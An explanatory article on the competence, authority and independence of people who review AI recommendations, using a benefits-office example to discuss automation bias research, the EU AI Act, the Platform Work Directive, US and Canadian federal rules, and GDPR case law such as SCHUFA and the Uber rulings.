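# Competence and authority of people who oversee AI decisions, and the risk that junior staff defer to the system

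## What a reviewer of AI decisions does and what the job depends on

In human oversight of AI, a person called the reviewer (or "overseer" in some laws) checks what an AI system recommends or does and can correct it. Public offices, employers, banks and hospitals rely on this where a mistake could leave someone without an income, a job or a correct diagnosis, and many laws now require it. The job depends on competence, authority and independence. Competence is the knowledge and skill to judge a case and recognise when the system is wrong about it. Authority is the power to change the outcome without needing permission that is rarely given. Independence is the freedom to disagree without being penalised or pressured by superiors, colleagues or targets.

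### One case in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that recommends stopping payments in 1,000 cases a month. In 60 of those cases the recommendation is wrong, because the claimant is entitled to the money. A reviewer must decide each case before any payment stops. The office has four reviewers, two of them in their first year. If they share the work evenly, each decides 250 cases a month, including about 15 where the recommendation is wrong and nothing marks it as different from the rest.

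One of the 60 concerns a school cook who gets help with the rent. The system finds a large deposit in the cook's bank records, treats it as undeclared income and recommends stopping the payment. The deposit was an insurer's payout for furniture ruined in a flood, and under the office's rules caseworkers must disregard such payouts. The insurer's letter is in the file as a scanned attachment. The case goes to a first-year reviewer.

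If the reviewer accepts the recommendation, the payment stops and the cook has to appeal. The reviewer may instead open the letter and override the system, which means making a decision that departs from its recommendation, and the rent money then arrives as usual. A reviewer who is unsure whether the rule covers furniture may escalate the case by asking a senior colleague to decide. Escalation means passing a case, or a concern about the system itself, to someone with more expertise or power.

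### Checking decisions and monitoring the system

Suppose 20 of the 60 errors occur because the system reads insurance payouts as income. Each reviewer sees about five of these errors among 250 cases a month. All four reviewers could correct every one they see without suspecting a common fault. Someone who looked at all the month's overrides together would find 20 of the same kind and could ask the provider, the organisation that developed the system, to fix the fault.

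*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people work with it. A further layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

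One of the framework's worked examples is a system that scores recorded job interviews. A hiring manager can notice that bad sound has spoiled one applicant's transcript and ignore the score. Only the technician who watches the averages can see scores shifting for a whole group of applicants. Under the framework, a reviewer who detects a risk they cannot deal with flags it to another layer of oversight, which is escalation in its second sense. The layers can also interfere with each other. Writing down who did what in the hiring example exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would end up responsible.

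*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes a related distinction between a person who acts as a gate, without whom no decision is made, and one who acts as a switch, who stands outside a process that runs by itself and can redirect it. The benefits reviewers are gates. They would be switches if the office changed its rule so that payments stopped after five days unless a reviewer stepped in. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor the process and intervene, so a person who clicks "approve" on every case is a gate but not an overseer.

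That usage is stricter than most, but it reflects a sound concern that a reviewer who has to clear 250 cases a month is part of the process and may become too involved to criticise it. When one person must hold both roles, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level.

### What effective review requires

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the role and train people for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The four reviewers should therefore be judged by how many of the 60 claimants keep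 their money and how much damage mistaken overrides do, not by how many files they sign each month.

For what the individual reviewer needs, the framework builds on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
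- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a task so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

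All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Competence, authority and independence overlap a lot, but each covers some things the others don't.

Competence is missing from the list on purpose. Sterz and colleagues argue that it supports the other conditions, above all epistemic access, and that a person without it is unlikely to be effective. In the cook's case, a reviewer who doesn't know the rule on payouts may read the insurer's letter and still accept the stop. Training helps with this, but Gaube and colleagues point out that the relevant information must first be available. If the screen shows the system's summary and leaves out the attachment, even a veteran who knows every rule will fail, and training won't help.

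Authority corresponds closely to causal power. Suppose the reviewer now knows the rule and rejects the recommendation, but a team leader habitually reinstates every recommendation the reviewer rejects. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. Lacking authority may also make the reviewer less competent. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash that followed, than those who had one. The experiment measured these feelings, not skill, but a reviewer whose rejections never count has little reason to keep reading files closely. It would also be unfair to blame this reviewer for the cook's lost rent, since on Sterz and colleagues' account a person without causal power is not morally responsible for the outcome.

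No single one of the four conditions covers independence. Pressure from above mainly affects intentions, and Gaube and colleagues list a similar item, the overseer's willingness to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, addresses independence more directly. Operators should be able to act independently and without fear of repercussions, according to *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary of the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

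Suppose the first-year reviewer knows the rule and has a working override button, but is still on probation, and each override requires a written justification and slows progress towards a monthly target. The reviewer lets the decision stand, and the cook's payment stops. Sterz and colleagues hypothesise that having to file a report after each override can have this effect. Some evidence suggests that effort matters even without a boss involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

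All these failures look alike in the office's records, because each shows only that the system recommended a stop and a reviewer agreed, but their remedies differ a great deal. Suppose the four reviewers recognise 45 of the 60 wrong recommendations but dare to reject only a third of those, so that 15 claimants keep their money. Training the reviewers to recognise all 60 would raise that number to 20 if they still rejected only a third, while removing their fear of rejecting recommendations would raise it to 45.

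### Automation bias

A reviewer who has all of this may still miss the insurer's letter, because working with a system changes what people look at. Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence in plain view.

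The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in an early experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*. In the experiment, 80 students worked at a simulated flight display and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on the other 6. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always correct.

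Students working with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while those working without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. They still did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

Too much trust explains only part of this. The students with the aid underrated it, thinking that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right. Both figures were actually 94%. They still went along with most of its mistakes. Students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, so trust matters somewhat. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to words like "complacency" for this reason. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas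 on breast X-rays, and found that people could make errors of omission even when they mistrusted the tool.

Alberdi and colleagues propose other causes. False alarms take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader may also start to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on an area the software left unmarked. Both can happen to readers who are not lazy or gullible, and telling people to trust the tool less would not fix either problem.

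In the benefits office, a reviewer who accepts any of the 60 wrong recommendations makes an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to see. The system highlights the cook's deposit but not the insurer's letter, so the reviewer studies the deposit and never opens the letter. Claimants whom the office underpays are not among the 1,000 cases, and only someone monitoring the whole system could find them. Research can also miss errors of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the US Military Academy with the general public, counted only following incorrect advice as automation bias, because its design gave respondents no opportunity to make an error of omission.

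### When agreement is the right answer

Deference means accepting a recommendation in place of one's own judgement, whether from trust, lack of skill or fear of the consequences of disagreeing. Automation bias can cause it, but people can also defer without being biased, as the probationer does by signing despite knowing that the cook is entitled to the money.

Frequent agreement with an AI doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is deferring to it, because a good system is usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. They were right between 62% and 67% of the time, depending on how the screen presented the advice, but would have been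 right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of it.

If the benefits reviewers rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as these participants, they would save about 23 of the 60 claimants from a wrongful stop and wrongly override about 260 of the 940 correct recommendations. That would be worth doing only if a wrongful stop were more than 11 times as bad as a payment wrongly continued. It might be for someone about to lose a home, but an office should make that choice knowingly. The comparison is also harsh on the reviewers, because a caseworker has training and can telephone the cook, whereas Mishra and colleagues recruited ordinary car buyers, who saw much the same photographs and specifications as the AI did.

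Some philosophers argue that if a source is reliably better than you, you should let its verdict replace your own reasons, because mixing in your weaker judgement only lowers your accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems deserve strong deference, but treats their output as one weighty reason among others rather than a replacement for the user's own. On this view, users should defer unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The run of misread payouts is an example of recurring errors, and the insurer's letter is an example of evidence the system plausibly did not consider.

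Lange's view fits the reviewer's job better than total replacement does, because reviewers have an advantage over the system in what they can find out, not in how well they weigh the same facts. On this view, deferring by default takes more work than it sounds, because a reviewer who has not opened the file cannot know whether it contains something the system missed.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) draws the same boundary. It classes following an accurate system on everything as mere compliance, because appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Deference is therefore a fault when it replaces judgement. Its plainest form is rubber-stamping, which is approving recommendations without considering whether they are right. A low override rate (the share of all recommendations that a reviewer rejects) does not prove rubber-stamping,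 because a reviewer in this office who never made a mistake would reject only 6%.

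## What AI and platform-work laws require of overseers

The benefits office would come under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on both providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses one. The duties are heaviest for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. One of these uses is assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the office would be the deployer of a high-risk system. Its duties as a deployer begin in December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

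### A reviewer does not make a system low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations and a person decides every case. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and adding a person to the process does not change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so it cannot also exempt a system from that status.

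Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. How people work with the system can help to show this. A tool that sorts incoming letters by type might qualify. The benefits system recommends the outcome itself. It probably also profiles claimants, since it evaluates their finances automatically, and profiling rules out the exemption altogether.

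Splitting the system into parts would not help either, because the European Commission would treat parts that jointly influence a decision as a single system. If the letter-sorting tool contributed to the recommendation, and filed the cook's insurance letter where it would go unread, the tool would be part of the high-risk system.

Article 6(3) mentions influence on decisions, so the provider could still argue that a thorough review leaves the system with no real influence on the outcome. That would be hard to argue in this office, where the system chooses which 1,000 claimants the reviewers look at and which deposit they look at first. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the draft ran until 23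 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 deals with the design of the system. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Each system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people who oversee it:

- to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
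- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

All five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool needs less oversight than a dangerous one. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is mainly for the risks that remain after these other requirements are met.

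In the benefits office, much of this depends on the reviewer's screen. The provider would have trouble meeting Article 14 if the screen left out the insurer's scanned letter, or if it had an "accept" button but no practical way to refuse. Reversing an output would mean restarting the cook's rent payment after it has stopped, so the payment system has to respond to the reviewer's decision too. The Act does not define a safe state for a system like this one, but payments should probably continue until a person has looked at the case. A halt that froze payments would cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent.

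Article 14 requires providers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure or reduce it. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a warning at login and a page in the manual. Awareness alone may not achieve much. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could err, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. The Act also describes the bias as relying too much on output, which fits errors of commission better than errors of omission.

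Providers may identify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person check certain cases, instead of building them all into the software. A deployer should read the instructions for use before drawing up a rota, because they may contain staffing requirements that nobody mentioned during the sale.

### What the deployer must supply

Article 26 is the part of the law that concerns the four reviewers. Its second paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the central requirement for anyone setting up a review, and an office that trains its reviewers well but ignores their overrides meets only part of it.

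The third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The office can therefore have four people handle 250 cases each, or have two specialists handle the difficult ones. It may use first-year staff if they have what the second paragraph requires.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system as a whole operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) without undue delay, and suspend its use. The run of misread insurance payouts might well meet that threshold. The duty falls on the office, but the reviewers see the errors. Article 26 does not expressly require a way for a reviewer who notices a pattern to reach a manager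 who can suspend the system, so the office would have to create one.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them and unless other law sets a different period. In this office, six months of logs would cover 6,000 recommendations, about 360 of them wrong. If the logs also recorded what the reviewer did and when, they would be valuable evidence of how the review works. Whether they record this depends largely on the provider's design, so it is worth asking before buying.

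Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office may face less financial pressure than a bank that commits the same breach.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), the provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A trainee who may only pass matches on to a sergeant may lack the authority to be one of them.

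How much the rule helps depends on the meaning of "separately", which the Act does not define. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm only one in 25. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair will still wrongly confirm one in five. Real pairs will fall between these rates, and a junior officer paired with a superior may be closer to one in five.

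The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the most consequential uses of the technology, so the Act's strictest staffing rule may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exemption has to come from legislation. The rest of Article 14 applies even to exempt systems. Article 26 also bars law enforcement authorities from relying solely on a match from recorded material to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone.

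### What the Act leaves open

Neither article specifies a qualification, grade, minimum length of service, number of training hours or test for reviewers. Each requirement depends on what is "necessary" for the task. There is a fair argument for this, since the same sentence has to cover caseworkers, border guards and recruiters, and no single diploma would suit all three. Recital 91, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, which is also a loose term. An office that wants to spend little on reviewers can therefore set a low standard, and a first-year reviewer who feels out of their depth has no fixed minimum to cite.

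It would be hard to argue that a reviewer has the authority "necessary" for oversight if their team leader reinstates every recommendation they reject. The case is less clear for a monthly target that discourages overrides. A regulator might treat the target as a lack of support or of real authority, but the Act has no rule on targets, and the limit will remain unclear until regulators and courts have decided some cases.

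The Act also gives reviewers no specific protection from punishment for disagreeing with the system. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules might protect a reviewer who reported that the office had given nobody the power to override. But a reviewer who overrode the recommendation in the cook's case, and then got a poor appraisal for missing a target, has not reported a breach.

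Two kinds of document could fill in the detail. One is a harmonised standard, a technical standard the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who disputes the provider's compliance has to show what is wrong. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives a new target of the last quarter of 2026. By late October 2026, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

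DIN, the German standards institute, released a public draft of the oversight standard on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which suggests that the drafters did not think awareness was enough. Other headings cover overload, training material, and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Only the part on remote biometric identification has separate headings for reviewer competency and for mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

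The standard may not settle much for the benefits office even when it is finished. It mainly concerns providers, since DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. After a standard is published, the European Commission must also check that it reflects the Act before the Official Journal can list it. A list of AI standards on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité includes a published European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none on the competence of people who check AI decisions.

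Guidance from the European Commission could also help. In its May draft on classification, the Commission described guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers as still to come. The July amendments require such guidelines to cover Article 26, but set no date for that part. They also require the Commission to request standards on deployers' obligations. Until the harmonised standards are available, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers a guide to human oversight with practical recommendations. It is a reasonable place to start, though following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

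### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start on 2 August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

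A system already on the market or in use before the relevant new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, this depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029, from a line first sold in 2027, and have no duties to its reviewers under Article 26(2) as long as the design had not changed significantly.

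Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits office started using its system in 2026 and the design never changed significantly, it would have until then to comply. If it brought in a new type of system in January 2028, the duties would apply from the first day.

The same regulation weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of AI systems of every risk level. The original version required them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", and of others who operate AI systems for them. A further sentence clarifies that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". White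 & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* still uses the phrase "a sufficient level" in its summary, but the final text does not contain it.

The European Union's stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. That reason is plausible for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it is less convincing for people who decide whether someone keeps their rent money. Article 26(2) will still require those people to have the necessary competence and training once it applies. Until then, Article 4 is the only general training duty in the Act that covers the office's reviewers. Data protection law already applies, and may require that a person have real influence over some of these decisions.

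### Protection for overseers in platform work

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, addresses the reviewer's fear of punishment. It covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, which use software to assign jobs, rate workers and suspend accounts. Under Article 10, the people who oversee these systems and evaluate their effects must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing that job.

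Article 10 also requires enough staff for effective oversight, which is more concrete than the AI Act's "necessary support". At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, and may have to modify the system or stop using it. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account.

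Suppose the first-year reviewer worked for a delivery app and checked proposed account suspensions instead of benefits. If the app ended the reviewer's probation because of too many overrides, Article 10 would be directly relevant. "Other adverse treatment" could also cover a withheld bonus or a move to worse shifts. The motive would be hard to prove, because an employer who dislikes overrides will seldom write that down and can usually cite speed or "fit with the team" instead. This protection works best where the platform records the reasons for overrides and keeps them separate from appraisals.

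The protection also depends on national law, because the directive required member states to pass their own legislation by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a reviewer generally can't enforce Article 10 directly against a private employer, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

EU law's explicit protection for people who refuse to let an app suspend a courier does not cover the benefits reviewers, because their office is not a labour platform. Oddly, reviewers who refuse to let the state stop someone's income have to rely on ordinary employment law and civil service rules.

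### Federal rules in the United States and Canada

The main US federal text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, not companies or state governments, and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It would probably cover a federal agency that used a system like the one in the benefits office.

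The memorandum is more definite about training than the AI Act is. People who operate high-impact AI need enough training and assessment to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be periodic and specific to the system, so a general introduction to AI at induction would not be enough. The memorandum is vaguer about authority. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, but the memorandum does not require that a particular employee be able to override a recommendation without asking a supervisor. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and their chief AI officers can waive them for individual systems in limited circumstances.

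Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, bases training requirements on the stakes of the decision. Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Level I has no specific training requirement. At level II, staff need documentation on how the system is designed and what it does. Level III requires training courses, and level IV requires recurring courses and a means of verifying that staff completed them.

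The level also determines who decides. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while a system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. Stopping someone's rent support can have effects that are hard to undo, which suggests level III, but much depends on how the department answers the questionnaire. If the system were rated level II, the department would not need a reviewer for each case.

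Canada's graded rules are the easiest to check because an auditor can ask for the course records. Those records would not show whether a reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation, or what happens to a reviewer who rejects one. Requiring a person to make the final decision prevents full automation but does not guarantee that the person feels free to disagree with the system. Neither North American text protects overseers from dismissal and discipline, as the Platform Work Directive does.

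The table compares the main provisions. "Necessary" is the legal text's own word and has no further definition there.

| Text | Competence | Training | Authority | Support | Protection for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (all AI systems) | No set level | Measures to support AI literacy | None specified | None specified | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 (providers, high-risk) | System must enable reviewers to understand its limits and interpret its output | None specified, except for biometric matches | System must let people disregard, override, reverse and stop it | Suitable interface tools | None |
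| AI Act, Article 14(5) (biometric matches) | Necessary, for both people | Necessary, for both people | Necessary; no action until both confirm, with exceptions | None specified | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) (deployers, high-risk) | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | None; whistleblower rules cover reports of breaches |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, including power to override | Enough staff for effective oversight | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
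| M-25-21 (US federal agencies, high-impact) | Able to interpret and act on output | Specific to the system and periodic | Oversight and intervention suited to the use | None specified | None |
| Canadian directive (federal departments) | Able to review, explain and oversee the system | From nothing specific at level I to recurring, verified courses at level IV | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Documentation from level II | None |

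## When human review counts under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the benefits office, so the office can find out whether its reviewers count without waiting for the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop the cook's rent payment would meet both conditions.

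If a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, it is not "solely" automated and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. If nobody is meaningfully involved, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person it affects, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or that person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected must also be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. A claimant has no contract with the benefits office, and consent means little from someone who needs the money, so in practice the office would need a statute authorising the decision.

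An organisation that wants to automate therefore has a good reason to claim that a person decided.

### From the European guidelines to SCHUFA

Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For the review to count, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

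The phrase requires both authority and competence. A veteran whose rejections are always overturned would fail the test, and so would a team leader who can overrule the system but doesn't know the rule on insurance payouts. The phrase does not mention independence, so the probationer who is afraid to override the system would probably fail for lack of real influence instead, though that is harder to prove from the outside.

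The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score was calculated.

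According to a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), Article 22 can apply even if a person takes the final decision, provided that the decision mainly depends on the score. This is a problem for anyone who runs a review, because even a perfect reviewer in the benefits office would accept 94% of the recommendations, and it is unclear whether that office would be "drawing strongly" on its system.

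The better reading is that the outcome does not depend mainly on the recommendation if the reviewer has looked at the file and would have reached the same result without the system, but does if the reviewer would have signed whatever appeared on the screen. The SCHUFA judgment does not spell this out, so an office where reviewers agree with the system at a high rate should expect to have to explain why.

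### The Uber and Ola rulings and the 2026 fine

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers Uber had removed from its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that people had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the appeal court rejected the argument, finding on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act".

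The court did not prescribe a qualification, rank or amount of training for reviewers. The ruling matters because the court examined what the human contributed instead of simply accepting the statement that a human was in the loop. On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions. That dispute was mainly about drivers' access to information and adds little on what a reviewer must know or be able to do.

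The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making, not for poor human review. It announced the fine on 21 August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

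The authority fined Uber over decisions it found to be fully automated, not over reviewers who were poorly qualified, badly trained or too timid. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore doesn't establish whether an organisation with weak reviewers complies with the law.

Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

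The case also shows why the timing of human review matters. Uber pointed out that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, answered that a person should have looked at these decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A later review may correct a mistake, but by then the driver has already lost income. Benefit claimants would likewise go without money if an office stopped their payments at once and had reviewers look at the files the following week.

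In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, the law behind the fine, from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. This is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026, and PPC Land still described it as a proposal that August.

### The Dutch authority's questions about reviewers

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has also published the most detailed guidance on what makes a human review meaningful. The final version appeared in July 2025 and groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The regulator's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help for organisations, so a missing item doesn't automatically make a decision unlawful. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful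 human intervention*, lists real authority to override, manageable workloads, training and monitoring of override rates among the guidance's elements.

The March 2025 consultation draft of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) contains dozens of questions about the reviewer's role and standing. They include whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, whether they have basic knowledge of statistics and know how often the algorithm is wrong, and whether they can obtain information it did not use. Other questions cover how many cases reviewers must decide each day and what happens to them when they disagree.

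The question about deciding without the algorithm is probably the most useful for a first-year reviewer, because someone who has never assessed a claim unaided has nothing to compare a recommendation with. But the draft accepts that one person may not master both the subject and the system, especially in a field like medicine. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who judge the cases work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. In the benefits office, that might mean a caseworker who knows the rule on insurance payouts and an analyst who knows that the system tends to misread those payouts.

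Under the draft, relevant data includes more than the file that the algorithm processed. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The cook's insurance letter is a fact of this kind.

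According to the draft, authority must exist in practice as well as on paper. In another example, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. The manager has the rank, and enough knowledge to spot the mistake, but can't correct the record because nobody has ever explained how.

There is less law on reviewers' competence than on their authority. The draft cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. This goes further than the Uber ruling because it makes preparing reviewers part of the organisation's duty.

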